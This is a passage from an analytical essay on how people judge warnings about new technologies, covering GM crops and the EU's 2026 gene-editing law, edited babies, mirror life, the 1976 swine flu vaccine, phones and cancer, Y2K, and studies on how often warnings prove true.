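Concentration did increase, and Mooney was right about who would own the seed. According to the US Department of Agriculture, two companies, Bayer and Corteva, supplied the seed for 72 per cent of American maize acreage and 66 per cent of soya acreage in 2018–20. Patent law and lenient merger policy contributed to this concentration. Seed prices for crops that are mostly modified rose by 463 per cent between 1990 and 2020, while the prices farmers received for crops in general rose by 56 per cent. Some of the increase paid for better seed, and farmers were unlikely to keep buying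 seed that left them worse off.

The most notorious version of the fear, that companies would sell plants with sterile seeds, did not come true. In 1998 campaigners publicised a patent on such plants, which they named "Terminator" technology. Monsanto promised the next year not to sell them, and no company has sold them.

### What strong opponents know

Public opposition has focused on eating modified food, and the claim that it is unsafe has the weakest evidence. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Philip Fernbach and colleagues tried to explain why that opposition is so strong. They asked a representative sample of 501 American adults how strongly they opposed modified food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them true-or-false questions about science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms.

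The more strongly people opposed genetically modified food, the lower they scored on the test and the better they thought they understood the subject. The researchers found a similar pattern among more than 1,500 people in the United States, France and Germany, and in a study of gene therapy, but not in attitudes to climate change.

The study has limits. It tested general science and genetics, not knowledge of seed prices or resistant weeds, and people can object to Monsanto's market power without knowing basic science. More than 90 per cent of participants opposed modified food to some extent, so most opponents were not extreme. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether ignorance causes opposition. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues offer better evidence that knowledge matters. They reported in 2019 that students became more favourable to modified food after spending five weeks learning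 about the science behind it.

Information will not persuade everyone. Sydney Scott and colleagues found in 2016 that 64 per cent of Americans in their survey opposed genetically modified food, and 71 per cent of those opponents wanted it banned whatever its risks and benefits. Many of them were disgusted by the idea of eating it. A study of rats is irrelevant to someone who believes that moving genes between species is simply wrong.

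### Why Americans don't divide by party

In a 2016 Pew survey, 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats thought genetically modified food was worse for people's health than other food. In the same year, about seven in ten Democrats but fewer than a quarter of Republicans told Pew that human activity was the main cause of global warming.

Modified crops did not split Americans badly along political lines, even though the warnings accuse large companies and call for regulation, so political outlook alone does not decide which warnings people believe. The most likely reason is that political leaders did not signal which side to take. Neither party made opposition to the crops part of its identity, and members of both voted for the labelling law that Congress passed in 2016. Party cues may also explain why Fernbach's pattern did not appear for climate change, where people can take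 a position from their party without feeling that they understand the subject.

### Why Europe and the United States diverged

Europeans were initially willing to buy genetically modified food. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from modified tomatoes, which was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well. By 1999 both had withdrawn it. The European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and today its farmers grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In the United States, by contrast, more than 90 per cent of maize, soya and cotton is modified.

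The mad cow scandal is the usual explanation for Europe's stronger opposition to genetically modified food. It surely hurt, but Poortinga and Pidgeon found that trust in regulators largely reflected people's existing feelings about the food, which suggests that distrust of regulators was not the whole cause. Law and politics also mattered. American agencies treated the crops as new versions of familiar products, while European law singled them out because of how they were made. American farmers and companies had much to gain from the crops, but the first ones offered European shoppers nothing. By 1999, Green parties had joined several European governments, and supermarkets were competing to be free of modified ingredients.

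American and European opinion differed less than policy did. In 2018, 49 per cent of Americans told Pew that genetically modified foods were worse for health. They mostly ate them anyway, because few packets mentioned them until labelling became compulsory in 2022. Europeans also consume the crops indirectly, since their farm animals eat large amounts of imported modified soya.

### The new European law

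The European Union has relaxed its rules for plants made with new genomic techniques, such as gene editing. These techniques can change a plant's own DNA or add genes from species it could breed with. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that such plants counted as genetically modified organisms. The European Commission proposed separate rules for them in 2023, and the Parliament and the member states adopted these on 17 June 2026. The new rules came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028.

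The European Parliament and Council's regulation *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding, with limits on the number and size of the genetic changes. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, most of the law on genetically modified organisms no longer applies to it. Its seeds must carry a label, but food made from it need not, and organic farmers may not use it. Category 2 covers the other plants made with these techniques. They still need authorisation, tracing and labelling, and individual countries may still ban their cultivation. Crops with genes from species they could not breed with stay under the old law.

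Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. The recitals list resistant weeds and harm to pollinators among the reasons. European lawmakers have thus kept strict rules for the traits that caused problems in the fields and dropped many of the rules that were based only on how a plant was modified.

Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their co-operatives, called the vote a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. In a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), critics accused the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The critics have a point about choice, since shoppers who want to avoid category 1 plants will have to buy organic food or rely on voluntary labels.

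### The first edited babies

In a television debate in 1977, Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that recombinant DNA could lead to the "genetic engineering of people". Berg, sitting next to him, had no patience with such arguments. In 1995 Berg and Singer took the possibility more seriously and endorsed the view that nobody should try to alter genes that pass to later generations unless there was a clear medical need and complete assurance of safety.

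By 2015 gene editing had made it practical to alter the genes that people pass to their children, and Berg and Baltimore joined a group of scientists who publicly discouraged anyone from trying. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to copy a natural mutation that protects against HIV. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had a safe way to keep him from passing it to his children. The edits did not match the natural mutation, and they may not have reached all of the girls' cells.

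Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, including more than 100 in China who signed a letter calling it crazy. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Those who had warned that somebody would do this too soon were right, but their warning did not stop him. Nobody has reported that the children are ill, but they are still young. One piece of evidence of harm, a 2019 study suggesting that people with two copies of the natural mutation died earlier, was retracted within months because of an error in the data.

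People who agreed about the experiment still disagreed about a ban. In 2019 Berg and 17 others called for a global moratorium on gene editing that future generations would inherit. Baltimore opposed it, arguing that fixed rules don't suit a fast-moving science. Cobb notes that most countries prohibit the practice. In 2025 three associations of scientists and companies working on gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, while new American companies were raising money to study embryo editing.

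### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror life, such as a bacterium built entirely from mirror-image molecules. No such organism exists. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one of them. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks and DNA of right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

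The danger comes from the same property. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules and destroy them with enzymes that fit those shapes. Mirror bacteria might escape these defences, along with the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. They could live on the few nutrients that have no handedness. In the worst case, they would spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove them. The scientists thought making such a bacterium would take at least a decade, and asked others not to try unless new evidence showed it was safe.

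One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. When 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the anniversary, Adamala argued for discussing dangerous technologies before they become common, Michigan Public reported. The participants drew up statements on several technologies, and in one they rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable. In 1975 a researcher said he had swallowed his engineered bacteria without ill effects, and in 2025, according to Cobb, a participant similarly offered to drink a mixture containing his synthetic microbe.

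Most of the response has been favourable, probably because there is no market for mirror bacteria and few scientists' careers depend on them. The main dissent is over how soon one could be made and what to do about it. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in 2025 that a mirror bacterium is much further off than the warning implies, and that fear of it should not hold back useful work on the molecules. The 38 scientists also wanted to let that work continue, but the two sides disagree about how close to a living cell it can safely come. Berg's generation could settle its argument through experiments with weakened bacteria and mice, but testing a whole mirror bacterium would require making one first.

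## How false alarms and averted disasters feed scepticism

James Watson belittled the pause in genetic engineering by comparing it with the fallout shelters of the early 1960s. Many people similarly judge a new warning by recalling an old one whose predicted harm never happened. Some of those old warnings were false alarms, but others were about real dangers that were averted, and people later mistook them for false alarms.

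### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught influenza, and one died after a forced march. Some had a new strain, swine flu, that resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. It had infected more than 200 recruits, none of whom was known to have been near pigs, so it was spreading from person to person.

David Sencer, director of the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole country before the next winter. He argued in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed in March, and Congress approved about $135 million. The warning was about a disease, but the injuries that followed came from the vaccine, which is a technology.

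Manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the government accepted liability for injuries. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that this made people think something was wrong with the vaccine. Ten days after vaccination began in October, three people over 70 with heart disease died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. The vaccine had not caused the deaths. Donald Millar, who ran the campaign, explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on an ordinary day, so some were bound to die soon after an injection. Officials had expected such deaths but had not warned the public.

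In November, doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in people who had just had the vaccine. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) reports 1,098 cases nationwide over four months, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. It attributes just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations to the vaccine, or roughly 400 cases in total. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

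Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study that the next administration commissioned, put the risk of death from the side effect at about one in two million. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans, or one in 2,500. Counting only deaths, and assuming a fully effective vaccine, vaccination was therefore worthwhile if the chance of another pandemic like that one was above

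2,500 / 2,000,000 = 1 in 800.

The campaign was not obviously a foolish bet, although nobody knew the vaccine's risk at the time. But this calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, and one of Sencer's advisers preferred a third option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. Sencer feared that the flu would then spread faster than doctors could vaccinate, as it had in 1957. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that he should have decided separately when to manufacture the vaccine, which had to start at once, and when to inject it, which could have waited for a second outbreak. Leading sceptics in the states told the two that their states could have vaccinated people within two months. If that was true, storing the vaccine would have kept most of the protection and avoided nearly all the injuries.

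Sencer had also refused to say how likely a pandemic was, although almost every expert he consulted thought it less likely than not. Ford had therefore promised to protect the public from a danger of unknown probability. As the months passed without a case, he had no agreed point at which to change his mind.

Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying "wolf" when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. They found that doctors, journalists and politicians remembered the 1976 programme as a fiasco. They thought the effect on the wider public was small, but admitted that nobody had good information about it. In 2009 a different swine flu did cause a pandemic, which killed about 12,500 Americans by the CDC's estimate, so anyone who dismissed it because of 1976 was wrong.

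### Do mobile phones cause brain cancer?

In January 1993 David Reynard, from Florida, said on American television that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. Shares in phone companies fell. A judge later dismissed his lawsuit for lack of scientific evidence, but the fear spread as mobile phones became more common.

Physics gave some reason to doubt that phones cause cancer, since radio waves carry too little energy to break DNA, which is how X-rays cause it. To check for some other effect, researchers asked people with brain tumours how much they had used their phones and compared the answers with those of healthy people. The largest such study, Interphone, covered 13 countries and found no overall increase in risk. *Ecological Analysis of Spatiotemporal Patterns in Brain Tumor Incidence* notes that Interphone found a higher risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, among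 the heaviest users, who reported more than 1,640 hours of calls, or about 27 minutes a day for ten years.

The researchers cautioned that bias could explain this. Raymond Barglow writes in Skeptic magazine that patients looking for a cause may overestimate how much they used their phones, and that those who already suspect their phones may be keener to take part. The World Health Organization's cancer agency nevertheless classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011, based mainly on six studies, five of which relied on this kind of comparison.

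Following healthy people forward in time avoids both biases. Researchers have done this with 358,000 Danish phone subscribers, nearly 800,000 British women and, in a study published in 2024, more than 250,000 phone users. None of the three studies found that phone users had more brain tumours.

The World Health Organization has since commissioned thirteen reviews of radio waves and health from teams that included 85 scientists, according to *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and the World Health Organization's programme*. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 papers reporting studies of people and concluded with "moderate certainty" that phones probably do not increase the risk of the main brain tumours.

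National cancer figures point the same way. If the heaviest-using tenth of the population were two and a half times as likely to develop a brain tumour, the total number of cases would rise by

0.1 × 1.5 = 15 per cent.

*Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*, a Spanish study, notes that phone use is so widespread that even a fairly small added risk should show up in cancer registries. Pappas reports in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* that brain cancer has not become more common in Australia despite twenty years of rapid growth in wireless technology.

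Some scientists still disagree. Frank, Moskowitz and colleagues, in *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al*, allege serious flaws in the review. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, propose that phones make existing tumours grow faster. They point out that brain tumours take about thirty years to develop, so most patients in the studies must already have had a tumour when they bought a phone.

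The most awkward evidence comes from animal studies. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, a review partly funded by the World Health Organization, found strong evidence that radio waves cause certain heart and brain tumours in male rats. In the best-known experiment, researchers exposed the rats' whole bodies for about nine hours a day over two years. The reviewers say it is hard to choose the right measure of dose for people without knowing how the tumours arise.

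Hansen and Tickner had good reason to count this alarm as unresolved when they wrote. There is now much more evidence from long-term users, and the claim that ordinary phone use causes brain cancer looks like a false alarm, though some doubt remains about very heavy use. But the alarm has persisted, and in September 2026 the US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked the public for stories of harm from phones and Wi-Fi. Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer, told Pappas that the request would produce alarming anecdotes and almost no useful evidence.

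### Collectors of scares

Some writers collect such episodes to show that people are too ready to fear new technology. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997) is one of the best-known collections and the source of the complaint about nitrites in bacon. It describes more than two dozen scares, including mobile phones, saccharin, Three Mile Island and the supposed link between vaccines and autism. It attributes the scares to experiments that give rodents huge doses, a fear of synthetic chemicals and the precautionary principle. It suggests that Americans were responding less strongly to scares by the 1990s, perhaps because they had heard too many.

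Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, made a similar case about digital technology in a 2013 article on "technopanics", meaning intense public alarm about new media, especially when young people use them. One of his examples is the fear in 2006 that adult predators were using the social network MySpace to find children. The House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries restrict such sites, though the Senate never passed the bill. Two years later, a task force set up with state attorneys general concluded that young people were more likely to be bullied by their peers than targeted by adult predators.

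Thierer attributes these panics to nostalgia, the appeal of bad news and groups that profit from fear. He thinks people usually learn to live with a new technology, and that early restrictions deprive them of its benefits. His argument is more convincing for harms that people notice and can reverse. People could not feel the effects of leaded petrol, so they did not adapt to it. Thierer allows for precaution when a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

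*Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), by Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar at Harvard, covers nearly 600 years of resistance to innovations such as coffee, printing, tractors and recorded music. Juma argued that people oppose a technology because they expect to lose income, status or a way of life, and rarely just because it is new. In the 1880s, for example, American dairy farmers campaigned against margarine, calling it an unwholesome fraud. Congress taxed it, and several states ordered sellers to dye it pink.

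The dairy farmers' motives were plain, and their claims about health were mostly wrong. But manufacturers later changed the recipe, and by the late twentieth century many margarines contained trans fats, which increase the risk of heart disease. American regulators made food companies list trans fats on labels from 2006 (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019, *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*). The farmers had not foreseen this risk, since the margarine they attacked was made largely from beef fat. Still, someone who remembered the pink dye and dismissed every later worry about margarine would have missed a real one.

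The psychologist Amy Orben, at the University of Cambridge, used the history of such fears to make a different point. In a 2020 paper she recalled a 1941 study in which an American doctor judged more than half of the children examined to be severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben described a cycle that has since repeated with television, video games and social media:

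1. A new medium spreads among the young, and adults become alarmed.
2. Politicians take up the alarm and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory from the last medium to build on.
4. Good evidence arrives too late to guide policy, and by then people are worrying about something newer.

Orben complained that research is too slow to establish whether the fears were justified, but she did not conclude that they were baseless. Researchers never properly settled how radio affected children, and they still disagree about social media and teenagers' mental health. Critics who list radio and television as proven false alarms are often counting subjects that people stopped studying.

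### The year-2000 computer problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. Many of their programs were still running in the 1990s and would treat the year 00 as 1900. A pension program working out the age of someone born in 1940 would calculate

00 − 40 = −40

when the right answer was 60. It might then reject the record, stop the payment or crash.

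Programs that dealt with future dates or very old people failed before 2000. In 1992 a school in Minnesota invited Mary Bandar, who was 104, to join its infant class because the computer had read her birth year, 88, as 1988. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued its till supplier because the tills crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants as a test, the security system stopped letting people in or out.

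Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, brought the year 2000 computer problem to wide attention in 1993 with an article called "Doomsday 2000". Others made much wilder forecasts, of falling aircraft and months without electricity. Edward Yardeni, a prominent Wall Street economist, put the chance of a world recession at 70 per cent.

Companies and governments searched their programs for dates and repaired them. The thorough method was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper one was to have the program read, say, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and everything else as the 1900s. The research firm Gartner estimated that the world would spend $300 billion to $600 billion. American spending came to about $100 billion.

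Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A ground station that processed pictures from American spy satellites failed for several hours. In Britain, thousands of shops' card machines had stopped working a few days earlier because they were already processing dates in the new year. The worst known failure, which came to light only in May, was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given 154 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four of the women it had wrongly classed as low-risk had babies with the condition.

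### Was the money wasted?

A US Senate committee called its final report on the Y2K bug "Crisis Averted", but many people decided that the problem had been a hoax. Their best argument is that Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, yet had hardly more trouble. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Many small American firms had done so without a wave of failures.

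Defenders of the spending answer that Russia relied less on computers, and that countries that started late could copy repairs others had paid to develop. New versions of Microsoft's or IBM's software, they say, reached Italian customers as well as American ones. They also say that small firms mostly used recent, standard programs, while banks and governments depended on old ones written specially for them. Organisations, they add, had little reason to publicise failures they had fixed.

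These answers explain much, but perhaps not everything. If the danger had been as great and widespread as the gloomiest forecasters thought, at least one badly prepared country should have had a serious breakdown, but none did.

Suppose a bank spent £10,000 repairing each of 1,000 programs. Without the repairs, fifty would have stopped customers' payments, and the other 950 would only have printed a wrong date. The £500,000 spent on the fifty was well spent, and most of the other £9.5 million was unnecessary. But the bank could not tell which programs were the serious ones without inspecting them all, and inspection was a large part of the cost.

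The year-2000 fault was certainly real, because engineers set clocks forward and watched programs fail. Without repairs, some large organisations would very likely have been in serious trouble. The comparison between countries suggests that the richest ones spent too much on less important systems, but it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, since no country was cut off from the repairs made elsewhere. The repairs therefore probably averted harm, though with a good deal of waste, while the predictions of general collapse were false alarms.

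Destruction of the ozone layer is easier to judge than the year 2000 computer problem, because scientists measured the damage before governments stopped it. When people fixed computers before they failed, little evidence remained that the work had been needed. Voters seem to have the same difficulty judging efforts to prevent other disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported in 2009 that Americans rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although the two researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

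### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

The best evidence comes from tornado warnings, because the US National Weather Service issues thousands of them and records whether a tornado follows each one. About three in four are false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that those in areas with more false alarms killed more people. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. They allowed for factors such as the tornado's strength and the number of people in its path, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, and Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

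Surveys have produced conflicting evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to take shelter. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to do so. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found in 2019 that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people would shelter. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. Those who believed there were more false alarms were slightly more likely to shelter.

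False alarms about hurricanes also had a mild effect in one study. Officials twice ordered people to leave the South Carolina coast in the summer of 1996, and both storms came ashore elsewhere. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time.

In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. They followed a computer's advice less often when it had given many false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms made little difference. Telling them the probability of frost improved their decisions more. Sencer had refused to give Ford a probability for the flu.

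False alarms probably do make people less responsive to later warnings, but by less than in the story of the boy who cried wolf. This makes sense, since a tornado can kill and sheltering takes only half an hour. Even someone who knows that three in four warnings are false has good reason to go down to the cellar.

It is uncertain how far this applies to warnings about technology. They come from many people, concern different harms and may involve years of expensive change, so they could wear out people's patience faster. But a false alarm about phones gives people little reason to doubt a chemist who studies water pipes. Robinson and colleagues worry about another kind of fatigue, which arises when labels give the same sort of warning about large and small dangers. People who mostly see warnings about puppies, as they put it, may ignore a label that warns of a wolf. In the United States,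 compulsory warnings began in 1927 with poisons such as sulphuric acid, reached cigarettes in 1966 and multiplied from the 1980s.

### The argument from past false alarms

People who dismiss a warning because of earlier scares seldom set out their reasoning in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. People warned that earlier technologies would do serious harm.
2. Those technologies did little or no harm.
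3. The new technology resembles them in the ways that matter.
4. So the new technology will probably do little or no harm, and nobody needs to act on the warning.

This treats past warnings as a base rate, so it is only as good as its premises, and each of them often fails.

The usual problem with the first premise is how people choose the examples. The American Council on Science and Health included scares because they had attracted wide attention and, in its view, proved unfounded. Its list would look the same whether such scares made up 10 or 90 per cent of all warnings. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has the same problem, because it contained only missed warnings. Its editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution but, according to Hansen and Tickner, received no suitable ones. To estimate how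 often warnings are right, researchers would have to list them before knowing how they turned out, or at least without regard to the outcome.

The second premise mixes false alarms with averted harms. Suppose that out of 100 past warnings, 50 were wrong, 20 were right and people prevented the harm, and 30 were right and the harm happened. Someone who looks only at the results will say that 70 per cent of the warnings came to nothing. But if everyone had ignored the warnings, harm would have followed in 50 cases. The 70 per cent figure is a fair guide to how things turn out when people respond to warnings as they have in the past, so it is a poor reason to stop responding.

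The third premise requires the harms to come about in similar ways, and a shared name or a similar public mood is not enough. From the 1920s to the 1950s, many shoe shops used X-ray machines to show customers how their shoes fitted. Phones and these machines both give off "radiation", but only the X-rays can break DNA, so a good record for one is not evidence that the other is safe. Similarly, Juma's history of coffee and recorded music helps in judging a complaint from people whose jobs are at risk, but much less in judging a toxicologist's measurements. People now also apply the argument to artificial intelligence, where it must meet the same three tests.

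An earlier warning that came to nothing can be a poor reason to dismiss a new one, even when the two are closely alike. Many older computer systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and have room for only 2,147,483,647 of them. The count will reach that limit on 19 January 2038, and some systems will then read the date as December 1901. The fault is very similar to the year 2000 one, which programmers repaired. Someone who remembers the year 2000 problem as a hoax might expect nothing to happen in 2038 even if no one makes the repairs.

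## How often warnings have proved right

Few researchers have tried to count both the warnings that came true and those that didn't. Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) followed up 31 American health warnings from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of them valid. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, 2007) examined 88 cases of supposedly needless regulation and agreed with the critics about only four. The two studies measure different things, and neither gives the share of all technology warnings that prove right.

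### Mazur's 31 warnings

In 1977 Edward Lawless published *Technology and Social Shock*, a casebook of episodes in which news about a technology alarmed the American public. His team found more than 200 since the Second World War and wrote up 45. Mazur, a sociologist, dropped the cases that posed no serious threat to health, such as a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. The remaining 31 include thalidomide, asbestos, mercury in tuna, radiation from faulty televisions and injuries on artificial turf.

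By then, scientists had had at least 30 years to investigate. Mazur used their findings to judge whether each hazard was real, not whether the warning had been sensible at the time. He generally accepted the current position of bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences rather than relying on his own opinion of the science. He did so even when some experts dissented, because someone who looks hard enough can find an expert to defend almost any warning.

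American health officials began adding fluoride to drinking water in 1945 to prevent tooth decay, and opponents said, among other things, that it caused cancer. Mazur (2001), in *Looking Back at Fluoridation*, relied mainly on a 1993 review by the National Research Council, which found no credible evidence of a link in more than 50 studies. Opponents often cited research showing more cancer deaths in American cities with fluoridated water, but that research had not properly adjusted for age, and cities with older residents have more cancer regardless of fluoridation.

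Yet Mazur also thinks officials were reckless to recommend fluoridation for the whole country in 1950, halfway through a ten-year trial and with little evidence about long-term effects. People could reasonably have objected to it then, even if it later proved safe. Such verdicts can also change. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre tend to have lower IQs. That is about twice the level recommended for American tap water, and the programme could not determine whether the recommended level affects IQ.

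The 18 valid warnings make up 58 per cent of the 31. Even if the cases were a random sample, there are so few that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent. Mazur also judged some of the 18 by a generous standard. For example, nobody knows whether very low doses of X-rays do any harm, but regulators tell people to avoid them where possible. Mazur took that policy as society's judgement that the early warnings were right, although a regulator's caution is weak evidence that a harm exists.

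### What the true warnings had in common

Mazur mainly wanted to find signs that people could have used to judge a warning when it first appeared. The clearest was its source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. The warning about X-ray machines in shoe shops, for example, came from scientists who knew that large doses of radiation cause cancer and had no quarrel with the shoe trade. The warning about fluoride came from political activists in Wisconsin who called the chemical rat poison.

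Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own rather than among other health scares, according to J. W. Anderson's review of the book in Resources, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur had suspected that some alarms draw support from a popular cause. Opposition to fluoride fits this idea. It peaked in the early 1950s and in 1964, when many Americans feared communism and socialised medicine, and again around 1970, when the new environmental movement worried about traces of poison.

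The most heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be valid as the rest, although Mazur had expected them to be false more often. Heavy publicity is therefore a poor reason to dismiss or believe a warning.

Mazur's finding that warnings from established scientific institutions tended to be true is plausible, and it would have favoured the Harvard and Yale scientists who warned about leaded petrol. But his method partly produces this result, because he relied on established scientific institutions to decide which warnings were true. This matters little for thalidomide or asbestos, whose victims are beyond dispute, but more for small doses of chemicals, where institutions can share a blind spot for decades. With only 31 cases, a few different verdicts could also change the ratio considerably.

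### The 88 complaints of needless regulation

Hansen and colleagues started from the complaints of people who thought governments were too cautious. They searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts to find cases where someone had claimed that regulators acted against something harmless. Most of the 88 cases came from four works, including Mazur's book and the American Council on Science and Health's collection of scares.

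They then compared each complaint with reports by international scientific bodies or, where there were none, with national reviews and journal articles. They accepted a complaint only if it met their definition of needless regulation, which requires both official action and high confidence that the risk was not real. The table shows how many complaints received each verdict in Hansen and Tickner's 2013 update.

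| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Passive smoking and lung cancer |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy had risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| The regulation was needless | 4 | Saccharin |

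The four cases of needless regulation were saccharin, the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the long American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease that ruined much of the 1970 crop. The Department of Agriculture planned for extra planting in 1971 in case the blight struck again, but it did far less damage that year, probably because the weather was different.

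Food irradiation uses radiation to kill insects and bacteria. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved almost no new uses of irradiation until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food treated with normal doses was safe to eat.

Only the false warnings about saccharin and irradiation concerned a technology, since the flu and the maize blight were natural diseases. Hansen and Tickner seem to understate the harm that the mistake over irradiation did to consumers. They argue that it was small because better hygiene could have made food safe instead. But they also cite an estimate that food poisoning cost the United States up to $5.3 billion a year, so hygiene was clearly not keeping food safe, and an official analysis in which the benefits of irradiation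 were more than twice the costs.

### How much Cox's criticism matters

Cox thought counting needless regulations was an excellent idea, but that Hansen's group had used poor tests of whether a risk was real. In one case, they counted a risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product, which Cox thought showed carelessness rather than danger. They also treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. In another case, they took an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the dioxin in it was a real threat.

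This is a serious objection. A risk counted as real if people were exposed to a hazard. The criteria set no minimum size, so a trace of poison too small to hurt anyone could qualify. Counting a warning as a false alarm required high confidence that there was no risk at all, which scientists rarely have. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. When expert panels disagreed, Hansen and Tickner usually rejected the complaint of needless regulation.

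Four is therefore best treated as a minimum. If half of the 28 "real" risks and half of the 32 unsettled ones were in fact harmless, and regulators had acted on all of them, needless regulations would rise from 4 to 34. Better evidence has already moved two of the unsettled cases, mobile phones and genetically modified food, closer to false alarms. But the list also errs in the other direction, since it counts the link between mad cow disease and the human brain disease as unsettled, although scientists widely accepted it by 2013.

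Hansen and Tickner don't count baseless warnings that no government acted on. The Scientific Alliance, a British lobby group, criticised this in a commentary on Cambridge Network's website and called Hansen and Tickner's level of confidence a subjective judgement. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that anyone could try.

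Hansen and Tickner's study still shows that critics of regulation have compiled very unreliable lists of false alarms. The lists include the destruction of the ozone layer, air pollution and the link between passive smoking and lung cancer, and Cox's objections give no reason to doubt those dangers. The study does not support their further claim that needless regulations are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, because Hansen and Tickner did not search for both in the same way.

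### Why the results cannot be combined

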